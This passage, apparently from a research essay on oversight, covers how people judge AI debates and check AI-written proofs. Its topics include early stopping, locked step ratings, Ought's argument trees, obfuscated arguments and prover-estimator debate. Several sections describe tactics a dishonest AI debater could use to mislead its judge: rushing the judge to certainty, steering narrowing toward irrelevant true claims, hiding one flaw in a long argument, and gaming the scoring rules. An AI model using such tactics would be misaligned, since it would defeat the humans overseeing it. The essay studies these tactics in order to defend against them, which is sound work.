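Real rounds rarely settle the question, so a judge should usually stop at a lower credence than if they did. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer and, if it is wrong, the opponent has a 50% chance of exposing the error in the next round. The judge should then expect a 5% chance of learning that the answer is wrong. Otherwise, the judge's credence rises to 0.90 / 0.95, or 94.7%. On average, the round adds 0.19 bits of information, almost four times the minimum that justifies a round, so the judge should continue. With the same chance of exposing an error, another round stops being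 worthwhile at a credence of about 98.5%.

Michael and colleagues set the penalty for each extra round at 0.05, expecting judges to continue until they were very confident or had little more to learn. They calculated that a judge who was 90% confident would benefit from another round even if it raised their confidence by only 2 percentage points. Judges still stopped early. The researchers suggest that their penalty did not account for the time and effort of judging another round. They paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores, so a poor score affected only a judge's place on the leaderboard.

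Overconfidence is another explanation. These calculations all use the judge's own credence, so an overconfident judge will underestimate what another round could add. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Suppose a judge with that accuracy reports 99.5% whenever they feel this sure. Their average score is 0.88 × log₂(0.995) + 0.12 × log₂(0.005) = −0.92 before any penalty for rounds, which is only slightly better than the −1 they would get by saying 50% every time without reading anything.

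If the same judge knew their real accuracy, they would report 88% and expect a score of −0.53. They would also see that they could gain up to 0.53 bits, enough to justify ten more rounds. Instead, they believe they can gain only 0.045 bits, so they stop, which by their own estimate follows the scoring rule perfectly.

The judges' scores suggest that this kind of mistake hurt their performance. They averaged −0.89 in human debates. If they had always reported a credence of 84%, which was their average accuracy, they would have scored about −0.77 in debates of average length. They did worse even though they could adjust their credence to each debate, which should have helped.

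Distortion makes early stopping more likely, because a judge who discounts the arguments against the answer they favour becomes sure of it too soon. In a debate of fixed length, strong later arguments may still change this judge's mind, but if the judge can end the debate, the opponent may never get to make them. Debaters can also see from the running credences when the judge is close to stopping. Since the debaters' scores depended only on the judge's final credence in their answer, a dishonest debater gains by making the judge nearly certain before the other side can reply.

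### Rules that stop judges from deciding too soon

A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the number of rounds, as Carro and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. But judges must then read to the end of debates that one side has clearly won, and both debaters know which turn is the last. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters should always have to argue as if their opponent may get another turn, so that they can never count on a false claim going unanswered.

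A *minimum number of rounds* keeps that uncertainty. For example, the judge must read at least two rounds and can then stop at any point. With simultaneous openings, two rounds are the fewest in which each debater can answer the other. The rule adds little reading when turns are short. Michael and colleagues limited each turn to 750 characters, so a compulsory second round added at most 1,500 characters. With turns several pages long, the rule would add far more, and the designer might shorten the turns to compensate.

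The *forced reply after a switch* rule requires a judge who changes sides to read another round before giving a verdict. In the freezer debate, a judge who switched to the door explanation after learning about the gaps in the temperature log could not decide until the power-cut debater had a chance to explain them. The rule adds reading only when the judge has just changed their mind, which is when the reasoning behind the verdict has had the least scrutiny.

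The designer still has to define what counts as a switch, though. A rule based only on changing sides would count a judge who moves from 51% to 49% but miss one who falls from 95% to 55%, even though the second judge has learned much more. It is better to require another round after any large movement, such as 20 points in either direction. That round should include both debaters, so that the abandoned side does not get the last word. The designer also needs to limit the number of extra rounds, since a judge could swing back and forth indefinitely. After two forced rounds, for instance, the judge could give a verdict with a credence near 50%, and the designer could send the debate to more judges.

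A simpler rule would cover both cases by letting judges stop only when they have favoured the same side after two successive rounds. This would prevent them from stopping after the opening statements or immediately after switching sides. The judge of the spy story would have met this condition after the third round, having reached 60% and then 99%.

None of these rules helps a judge who settles on the wrong answer early and keeps it through every round, as most of the mistaken judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments may have done. Extra rounds may help other judges, since Engel, Glöckner and Timme's mock jurors often gave up a leaning based on one side's evidence after reading the other side's.

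Michael and colleagues also suggest rewarding accuracy more. Reducing the penalty for each round would have a similar effect in their scoring rule, but it would do little to persuade a judge who feels certain to continue. If the penalty were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the credence at which another round can't be worthwhile would rise only from about 99.4% to 99.9%. Money might work better because it could make up for the effort of reading on, but a judge with no doubts would still have no reason to continue.

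Michael and colleagues proposed the extra round without testing it. A designer could test it by recording the judge's verdict when they ask to stop, then having them read one more round and decide again. The designer could then weigh any gain in accuracy between the two verdicts against the added reading time. Judges would have to know in advance that asking to stop would not always end their work, or they might resent the extra round and skim it.

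## Asking for step ratings before the verdict

Extra rounds do little for a judge who settles on the wrong answer at the start and reads everything afterwards in its favour. A designer can also ask the judge for *step ratings* before the verdict. In each rating, the judge assesses how sound one step is, or how much weight it deserves, without having to settle the whole question. The verdict can then rest on more than the judge's overall impression.

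The table compares four procedures by whether they would stop a judge from leaning early, from distorting later steps, and from reaching a different verdict when the order changes. It includes the running credence because that looks like a way of rating steps, though it isn't one.

| Procedure | Early leaning | Distortion | Effect of order on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running credence after every turn | Reveals it but does not block it | Does not block it | Does not block it and may add recency |
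| Step ratings locked before the verdict | Does not block it | Blocks only later changes to the ratings | Blocks it in part |
| A different person for each step | Blocks leanings that come from other steps | Blocks it, except where prior beliefs cause it | Blocks it if the combining rule treats all positions alike |
| Debaters narrow the dispute to one step | Blocks most of it if the judge has not read the rest | Blocks most of it on the same condition | Blocks it except within the final exchange |

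### A running credence after every turn

1. Before the first turn, ask the judge for the probability that one of the answers is right.
2. After each turn, ask for the probability of that same answer again, with a sentence on what changed it.
3. After the last turn, treat the final probability as the verdict, or ask for a verdict separately.

Every number the judge gives here is about the whole question, so this procedure asks for repeated verdicts, not step ratings. Suppose a judge of the freezer debate puts the power cut at 80% after turn 3 and at 35% after learning about the backup battery in turn 4. The designer now knows what the judge thinks about the freezer, but not how strong the judge finds the battery point. The designer can infer that strength from the two verdicts only if the judge follows Bayes' rule. In that case, the odds on the power cut fell from 4 to 1 to about 0.54 to 1,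 so the judge treated the battery as evidence of about 7.4 to 1 for the door. A judge who overreacts to bad news about a favourite would seem to give the same point more weight at 80% than at 50%.

A running credence therefore prevents none of the three problems. It does let the designer see a judge's leaning develop, and a debater can use it to spot a misunderstanding, as in the debate about the Russian agent. But judging step by step can favour whoever speaks last.

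Outside the courtroom, asking questions along the way may do no harm. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences in studies of risky choice*, had 223 people choose between risky options. Removing the questions usually asked after each item, about the item itself and which option was ahead, did not significantly change the final choices.

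### Ratings that the judge cannot change later

Employers have long delayed overall judgments when assessing candidates. In 1956 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli army, saw that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their later success poorly. He instead had interviewers separately score six attributes, such as punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than an overall impression from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer gave it after the six scores, and combining it with the average predicted best.

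Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recount this in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review), which extends the method to business decisions as the *mediating assessments protocol*. They also cite dozens of hiring studies in which structured interviews led to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. Structured interviews usually change several things, including the questions and the scales, so these studies do not show how much of the gain comes from delaying the overall judgment.

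Under the protocol, the decision makers choose a handful of assessments in advance, rate each one on its own evidence, and discuss the decision only when all the ratings are complete. For example, if a company is considering an acquisition, each chapter of the report to the board ends with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favours or opposes the deal, leaving aside how much the topic matters. Board members make no general comments until they have reviewed every rating. Only a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud, ends the process early.

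Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe a venture capital firm whose members believe the protocol led to distinctly better investments in several cases, but they concede that its quantitative effects will take years to assess. Most of the evidence for the protocol therefore comes from hiring.

A version for debate transcripts could work as follows:

1. Before the judge starts, someone else divides the transcript into exchanges, each containing a claim and the other side's reply to it.
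2. The judge reads an exchange and rates how strongly it favours either answer, without stating an overall view.
3. The software saves the rating, and the judge cannot change it.
4. If a later turn bears on an earlier exchange, the judge adds a second rating beside the first and gives a reason.
5. After the last exchange, the judge sees all the ratings together and gives a verdict.

The judge should rate exchanges rather than single turns because debaters answer each other. In the freezer debate, the temperature log looks like strong evidence at turn 3, but the other side's reply at turn 6 removes most of its force. If the judge rated turn 3 alone and could never add to that rating, the record would still show the log as strong evidence.

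Locking the step ratings stops the judge from changing them to suit the verdict. Carbone's students misremembered their original ratings once they had convicted someone. Locking can also reduce order effects at the end, when a judge has forgotten the first exchange or gives the last one too much weight, because the early ratings are still on record.

Locking the step ratings before the verdict does not stop an early leaning from biasing them as the judge makes them. *Predecisional distortion of product information* reports two consumer experiments in which people distorted information about brands to favour the one in the lead, even when they had formed that preference privately and nobody had asked them to choose. This effect was roughly double the better-known distortion that follows a decision. If the same ratio held for debates, locking the ratings would remove the smaller distortion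 and leave the larger one.

Miller and colleagues also show how much distortion can remain in a format close to locked ratings. In their first experiment, most of the 515 students chose between pairs of risky options after reading five items about each pair. They rated each item as it appeared, before choosing. The researchers varied which option the first item favoured. On a nine-point scale, the students shifted their ratings of the later items toward that option by an average of 0.41 points, and this shift accounted for part of the first item's effect on the final choice. Students distorted less over four similar problems, but they still did so in the fourth.

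In their second experiment, with 214 people, distortion increased when earlier items stayed available, apparently because seeing them again strengthened the emerging preference. This is a problem for long transcripts, because a debate judge needs to look back when later turns refer to earlier ones. A reasonable compromise might be to let the judge look up a particular turn but hide the ratings so far, and certainly any running total, until the end.

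The designer can also collect some ratings before the debate begins. Carlson and Pearo (2004), in *Limiting predecisional distortion by prior valuation of attribute components*, studied this kind of remedy in choices. A judge of the freezer debate could say how much a missed service usually matters to a backup battery before knowing which side would rely on the answer. This only works for questions the designer can foresee.

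No published experiment seems to have asked people judging AI debates to rate the steps before giving a verdict. Liu et al. and Carro et al. asked their judges only about the whole question. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a proposal for future datasets by Liu, Rashkovan et al., has the judge report a win or a loss at the end with reasons, so data collected that way would not show how the judge rated each step either.

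### A different person for each step

A person who sees only one step cannot lean because of the others. Researchers who measure distortion already rely on this when they have a control group rate items out of context. The following procedure uses such ratings to decide the case instead of using them only as a benchmark:

1. Write the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the subclaims that support it below, and the evidence for each subclaim below that.
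2. For each step, collect what it directly rests on and the other side's reply to it, and leave out everything else.
3. Give each step to several people who have seen no other part of the tree, and ask how likely it is to be true if what it rests on is true.
4. Ask other people whether the subclaims, if they were all true, would establish the main claim.
5. Combine the ratings of each step, and then the steps, by a rule fixed in advance.

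The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a procedure of this kind on arguments that people wrote based on 51 reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. For each review, a staff member who had read it wrote a claim that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, and built a case for it from subclaims and quotations. A second person chose quotations to undermine each step. Participants who had not read the review estimated the probability that a single claim or subclaim was true. The main analysis covers 49 argument trees and 2,722 judgments, with at least four people rating each step.

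A claim passed only if raters found every step in its tree likely to be valid. Ought calls this a weakest-link rule. *Precision* is the share of passed claims that were true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that passed.

| What the raters saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
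| Subclaims and quotations, with a separate judgment of each step | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Calling every claim false would have been right about half of the time, so the best version is only a moderate improvement. Even this is optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, separately for each row. When they tried three different settings for the full trees, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%, and precision was as low as 60%.

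The raters also disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they gave even false claims a probability above 50%. The full trees did not clearly beat the one-step version. More importantly, no single rater read and judged a whole tree of subclaims. The experiment therefore shows that separate raters can catch some bad arguments, but not that they do better than one careful reader.

Many of the errors came from missing context. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sound like descriptions of teenagers to someone who hasn't read the review. The critic meant immature people in their twenties and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation could correct the impression.

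In another case, the claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the critic's pleasure that the film was spreading, but the critic was pleased about its artistic treatment of history. Raters missed the gap, and the rebuttal writer could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. Using one fixed setting, the researchers examined nine false claims that had passed and found that raters had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

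True claims can also lose context. Critics often praise a film by describing its scenes, without stating in any one sentence that it is good. Under the same setting, 12 true claims failed, and in six of them the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree.

AI debates would have the same difficulty. A rater who sees only turn 5 of the freezer debate, about the missed service, cannot tell why it matters, because the battery is introduced in turn 4. The designer could let each debater add a fixed amount of context to any step. Otherwise, whoever prepares the steps can decide the case by what they leave out. Ought suggests letting the other side rebut with its own claims as well as quotations, which would have helped with the film banned in China.

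The procedure also takes a lot of labour. Ought collected about 32 judgments for each full tree, which had four steps on average. At the same rate, a debate with forty claims would need about 300 judgments, though each would take much less time than reading the transcript. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure with human judges of AI debates.

### Narrowing the dispute to one step

The debaters can find the step on which they disagree most and have the judge rule on that one, instead of having people rate every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give an example in which one AI system proposes a large change to some software, and a second reviews it and claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer objects to one line of the trace, which relies on a library (a package of existing code). The first cites the library's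 documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. A person can now settle the matter by checking the version number, without understanding the whole change.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tried rules for this kind of narrowing with human debaters and human judges on physics problems. A procedure based on their rules would run as follows:

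1. Each debater gives an answer and a few claims that together support it.
2. Every round also contains one further question, namely which answer the claims support if they are all accepted.
3. Each debater can object to a claim made by the other side. The rules select one disputed claim, and it becomes the question for the next round.
4. The debaters repeat this until a judge could settle the remaining question with a short check.
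5. A judge who has not read the earlier rounds sees that question, with each side's evidence on it, and rules.
6. The ruling decides the debate.

The judge reads so little that they hardly have time to form a leaning or distort anything. The order of the earlier turns cannot affect someone who has not read them, though the order of the two sides' final statements still could. Step 5 needs a fresh judge because someone who had followed the whole debate would bring a leaning to the last question.

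The verdict now depends on which step the debaters reach. A dishonest debater would want to steer toward a claim that is true but doesn't settle the debate. In the freezer debate, the debater arguing for the power cut could press for a ruling on whether the electricity really failed at 02:10. The judge checks, finds that it did, and rules for that debater, even though the outage matters only if the battery failed. In a longer exchange, a debater who passes one check may also gain the judge's trust on claims that nobody checks.

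Barnes and Christiano encountered a similar trick, in which every claim was correct but the claims together were misleading. They address it with the further question in step 2. The door debater can accept that the power failed but dispute whether this supports the power cut as the cause. A designer can guard against the trick further by asking the judge separately whether the step is true and how much it would favour either answer if it were.

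A dishonest debater can also make an ambiguous statement early and later choose whichever meaning suits the branch under discussion. With AI debaters, the designer can save a copy of the system at the moment it makes the statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which does not know where the debate went next, and quote any contradictions to the judge.

A simple win-or-lose ruling can favor the dishonest debater when the two debaters disagree about a probability. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look more accurate whenever the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used for judges, the honest debater's expected score is −0.14 and the dishonest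 debater's is −0.27.

Barnes and Christiano describe the problems they met and the rules they adopted, but give no accuracy rates. There seems to be no test of this procedure with people judging AI debaters.

### Long arguments in which no single step looks wrong

Barnes and Christiano's main finding, the *obfuscated arguments* problem, counts against both separate raters and narrowing. A debater can often support a false answer with a long argument that contains a fatal error neither debater can locate.

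They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number. A standard test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

The method also works in ordinary arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer. One of these two steps must be false, but it is hard to tell which. The debater then supports each step in the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's logical version, two rounds of this produce four steps, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be false. Seven rounds would produce 128 steps,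 still with only one false.

A careful rater who saw one of those 128 steps would accurately judge it about 99% likely to be sound. The false argument would then pass a weakest-link rule with any ordinary cut-off. Multiplying the ratings gives about 37%, which is better but still far too high for an argument that certainly contains an error. Checking ten steps at random would find the error only about 8% of the time.

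An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step must hold, and raters would give it similar scores. Barnes and Christiano think they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they studied. They laid out two honest arguments, each with around 30 claims and less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which they say is probably unreasonable. Disagreement among Ought's raters supports this view.

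Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge should trust such an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds despite several flaws. Arguments are often this robust when many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way to reduce the problem. In earlier forms of narrowing, the opponent had to find the false subclaim. In their protocol it only has to estimate:

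1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks the question into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice breaks that subclaim down further, and Bob estimates again. The rules compare his new probabilities with his old one, and Alice earns points if she correctly predicted the direction of any inconsistency.
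5. In the last round, a human judgment on one small question replaces Bob's estimate.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among four, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice can win substantial points only by finding a subclaim he is badly wrong about, and her own obfuscation keeps her from finding one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. They also prove that an honest Bob can hold his own on average against a dishonest Alice, even an obfuscating one, using not much more computation than she does. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

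A number, ρ, measures an argument's stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 steps, a 0.5% chance of error in each can add up to a 50% chance of error overall, so ρ is 100. The protocol rejects arguments that depend on such precision, even correct ones.

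The guarantees also have practical limits. The bound on Bob's effort grows with 2^(3k), where k is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed advantage shrinks with every level of the debate. With ρ at 4 and three levels, it is 1/256 on a scale where the largest possible payoff is 1.

These theorems are not backed by experiments on people. They define the human's answer in the last round as correct, so they don't account for leanings or careless ratings. The judge's question in that round would be small, though, and the other evidence suggests people judge small questions best.

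### Combining the ratings

Anyone who collects step ratings needs a rule for combining them into a verdict, and should choose that rule before seeing any ratings. They can add up ratings of separate pieces of evidence, but they need a weakest-link rule like Ought's when an argument depends on every step, as a proof does.

In the freezer debate, the judge could rate three exchanges from −3 (strongly favours the door) to +3 (strongly favours the power cut).

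| Exchange | Locked rating |
|---|---|
| The power cut, the backup battery and its missed service (turns 1, 4 and 5) | −1 |
| The temporary worker who opened the freezer on Friday (turn 2) | −2 |
| The temperature log and the gaps between its readings (turns 3 and 6) | 0 |

The total is −3, so the rule decides for the door.

Adding up the ratings gives every exchange equal weight. Kahneman's average also weighted its ratings equally, and it still beat interviewers' impressions. But in their MIT Sloan Management Review article, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because criteria can interact. They suggest treating a few questions as make-or-break and answering those first. In the freezer case, a reliable reading showing the freezer was already warm at midnight would rule out the power cut, whatever the total.

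A weakest-link rule rejects more sound arguments as arguments get longer. Suppose raters pass a sound step 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. A sound argument of five steps passes 59% of the time, and one with a single flaw passes 33% of the time. With 20 steps, the figures fall to 12% and 7%. Longer arguments fail much more often, but a pass is no stronger evidence that an argument is sound. Better ratings of each step would help more than a stricter cut-off.

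Ought found that averaging several raters' scores for each step would have let more false claims through. Its best results for full trees came from a setting close to taking the lowest rating anyone gave. That protects against a shared tendency to believe claims, but it also means one careless rater can get a good argument rejected. When people judge the whole question, weighting their votes may help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting among human judges was the most accurate of the group methods they tried, at 65.3% compared with 45.8% before the debate.

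Debaters can also exploit any rule. If the rule adds up ratings, a debater gains by splitting one point into five. A designer can prevent this by grouping turns by topic, as in the table, and fixing the number of groups in advance. Under a weakest-link rule, a dishonest debater would do better to raise vague doubts about many steps, since only one doubt has to succeed.

The judge may also reach a verdict that the rule does not. Suppose the judge of the freezer debate rates the exchanges as above and then decides for the power cut. The designer could handle it like this:

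1. Record both results and leave the locked ratings as they are.
2. Ask the judge which step, or which combination of steps, explains the difference.
3. If the judge names something that no rating covered, add it as a new step, have someone who has not read the debate rate it, and apply the rule again.
4. If the judge can't name anything new, keep the result of the rule for routine work. If the decision is important, send the debate to new judges.

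A judge who points to the temperature log is probably still influenced by turn 3, because they rated the log 0 after reading the reply to it. If a judge instead says that an eleven-year-old freezer and a missed service together suggest neglected equipment, they have noticed a connection between turns 1 and 5 that the single rating may have undervalued. A fresh rater can judge whether that connection deserves more weight.

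In Kahneman's interviews, the average rating and the interviewer's later intuition together predicted better than either did alone, which is a reason not to ignore the judge's verdict. In training, where a score is more useful than a yes or no, the designer could average the rule's result and the verdict. But a debate judge's verdict is more likely to be manipulated than an interviewer's intuition, because AI debaters may have trained on thousands of examples to win it. A designer who suspects this should give more weight to the rule.

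Agreement between the rule and the verdict means little if the same person gave both the step ratings and the verdict. A judge who leaned toward the power cut throughout would have tilted each rating that way, so the total would match the verdict. Agreement is better evidence if different people rate the steps, although they may still share the judge's prior beliefs.

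## Checking a long proof step by step

The order of a proof can vary much less than the order of a debate. An experimenter can let either side of a debate speak first to test whether order affects the verdict, but can't swap two lines of a proof if the second depends on the first. The main concern with proofs is that sound early pages may make a reader too willing to accept a gap later on.

Authors usually split a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that the main argument uses. A reader who assumes each lemma is true until checking it can check the lemmas in any order, starting with the one that looks hardest. This would suit AI-written proofs like those in First Proof, which were often weakest at the hardest steps.

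### Filling in the missing reasons

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock call the reason a line follows from earlier ones its *warrant*. Authors often leave warrants unstated, so at each line the reader has to notice that a warrant is needed, work out what the author had in mind and decide whether it holds.

An early good impression could interfere with this checking. A reader who thinks the author is competent may take a missing warrant for a routine omission, or supply a better reason than the author had. Readers can also test a warrant in different ways. Inglis and Alcock cite a 2008 study in which the mathematics educator Keith Weber watched mathematicians fill gaps in proofs by trying examples instead of deducing the step.

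The examples a reader tries can decide whether they find an error. One of the proofs that Inglis and Alcock used contains the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. A reader who tries 5, 13 and 17 will find no problem, but one who tries 9 will see that the claim is false, because the only prime factor of 9 is 3.

### Mathematicians agree about false claims but not about gaps

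Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University to judge six short proofs. The first four were students' attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Cameras under the screen recorded where the participants looked.

| Proof | What a reader might object to | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
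|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draws a false conclusion from its own algebra | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Covers every case but in a clumsy order | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Leaves out the key fact about 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Relies on unstated facts about limits | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Makes a false claim in line 5 of 9 | 0 | 8 |

All the mathematicians rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, but they split almost evenly on the others, and Proof 3 shows why. Its step from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3" is valid because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Every mathematician knows this fact, but it is nearly the whole content of the theorem, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether the author may leave it out.

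Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for such splits. Some mathematicians may have noticed problems that others missed, in which case a short conversation should settle the disagreement. Or mathematicians may hold different standards for how much a proof has to spell out. Either way, a good impression can more easily influence a verdict on a gap in a proof than one on a false statement.

Proof 6 comes closest to testing the effect of a sound beginning, because the false claim about remainders follows four correct lines. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof anyway. A nine-line proof is too short to build much trust, though, and the researchers did not compare this version with one in which the false claim came earlier.

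The eye movements suggest how the mathematicians caught it. The mathematicians moved their gaze between lines about 50% more often than the students did, mostly between neighbouring lines. In Proof 6, they looked back from a line to the previous one and then returned an average of 14.9 more times at places that needed a warrant than at places that did not, compared with 5.0 more times for the students. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulae than the mathematicians did.

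### Whether mathematicians skim a proof first

A reader who skims the whole proof first could reach a tentative verdict before checking any step. Several of the eight mathematicians Weber interviewed in 2008 described reading for the overall structure first. In a later survey of 118 mathematicians, 92% agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line, and large majorities said they also skim when refereeing.

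Inglis and Alcock's recordings didn't show this. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos objected that averages hide differences between readings. From individual readings of Proof 5, they concluded that half of the mathematicians had read it through within the first 30% of their time.

In *Skimming*, Inglis and Alcock replied that a single early glance at the last line may mean nothing. One mathematician's gaze landed there after 0.6% of the reading time, perhaps because of a blink or a head movement, and did not return until 51% of the time had passed. When they plotted every glance, the fastest read-through took about 30% of the reader's time, which is slow for a skim.

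Both sides agreed that the proofs might have been too short to need skimming. For *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) therefore recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers they had chosen from their own fields. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the readings lasted 17 to 65 minutes. The researchers counted a reading as a skim if attention reached the last third of the paper during the first third of the time, and no reading met this definition. Five mathematicians read roughly from start to finish, and three others did so and then reread certain sections.

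These ten readers were reading as if to write a short review, not to check validity. That may matter less than it seems, since Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between the two purposes. A more serious problem, which Inglis and Alcock raise themselves, is that the whole hour may have been what mathematicians call a skim, with the line-by-line check coming later or never.

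If mathematicians check each step as they read, a leaning can build up only gradually, from the steps they have already passed. If the hour-long reading is only an initial skim, they begin the real check with an opinion of the entire proof, which could distort their judgment of every step. Eye movements don't show what readers believe, so to tell which interpretation is right, researchers would have to ask them repeatedly during the reading how confident they are that the proof is correct.

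### Trusting the author

A good impression can also come from outside the proof. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejía-Ramos, 2011) lists three ways mathematicians read a proof: line by line, as a set of modules, and by relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read it.

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university to test the effect of authorship. They wrote three short proofs with some details missing, such as the definition of a new variable. They first told the mathematicians that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture. Most accepted them, and one said she had assumed they were "going to be correct and good". Five said that the gaps were not much of a problem. The researchers then presented the same proofs as a student's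 work, and most of the mathematicians became more critical.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of trust. The colleague's version always came first, so the mathematicians may have become stricter because they were reading the text again. They also had good reasons to treat the two writers differently. A lecturer who skips a step can probably supply it, while a student who skips it may not know it is there. The mathematicians also wanted students to show they understood.

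An AI system fits neither role, because its polished writing resembles a colleague's but polish is weak evidence that the system could fill a gap. Davies and colleagues also cite work by Weber and Jennifer Czocher, who found that mathematicians tolerate gaps less when a proof is meant to establish a new result. That would make readers stricter with AI-written research, whatever they think of the author. A designer can hide which model wrote a proof so that a reader who admired the model's last proof doesn't go easy on its next one.

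### How experts label AI-written proofs

People who train or test AI systems on mathematics often need labels for individual steps as well as a verdict on the whole solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), people labelled the steps of AI-written solutions and stopped at the first error. Stopping there saves work, since later steps may depend on the wrong one.

Stopping at the first error also shapes the reader's impression of the proof. A reader who follows this rule to step 30 has just approved 29 steps in a row, while a reader who continues past small errors gets there with a list of them, which is a reason to stay alert.

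Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, dropped the rule for a different reason: the earliest error is often trivial. Their set of 888 labelled proofs includes an attempt to prove that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a fixed area. Partway through, the proof harmlessly mixes up two sign conventions for curvature. In the last of its ten steps, it concludes that the circle is shortest because only the circle passes a test that any shortest curve must pass, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. Under the first-error rule, the label would have marked the sign error and left out the fatal gap.

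Kong and colleagues therefore asked experts with PhD-level training to read the whole proof and separate *fatal errors*, which break the argument, from *recoverable errors*, which a small correction can fix. The experts could stop listing errors after the first fatal one, so there was still a cut-off, but a more useful one. They flagged cases they were unsure about for discussion.

The experts also saw AI-written assessments of each proof, including a guess at the first wrong step. Kong and colleagues told them not to trust these by default and to rely on their own judgment. Carlson and Russo's jurors distorted evidence despite a similar warning, so the instruction may not be enough to prevent this.

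Whether seeing an assessment early does harm depends on how good the assessment is. Suppose a reader working alone misses 20% of real errors, and an AI assessment catches 60% of real errors, with its misses unrelated to the reader's. Suppose also that the reader always recognises an error once someone points it out.

- A reader who checks the proof first and opens the assessment afterwards misses 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of errors.
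- A reader who opens it first, and then relaxes and misses 35% of errors whenever it reports none, misses 0.4 × 0.35 = 14%.

Opening the assessment first is worse than opening it last, but still better than having none. With a more lenient assistant, opening it first can be worse than having none. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs. If an assistant misses 62% of errors, the relaxed reader misses 0.62 × 0.35 = 22%, slightly more than the reader who works alone.

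Kong and colleagues use the experts' labels to score AI models as proof checkers, so labels that lean toward AI assessments would also distort those scores. If experts and models overlooked the same errors, the models would look more accurate than they are.

### Blind second readers

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested how far they could trust an AI checker that reviewed each answer eight times and rejected it if any review found an error. They took 600 AI-written answers to university-level problems, deliberately including many on which the eight reviews disagreed. One mathematician with a PhD or comparable training labelled all 600, and another labelled 180 of them without seeing the first one's labels. Neither knew which model had written an answer or what the AI checker had decided. A third expert settled disagreements.

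The two readers gave the same verdict on 89.4% of the 180 answers. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Fang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

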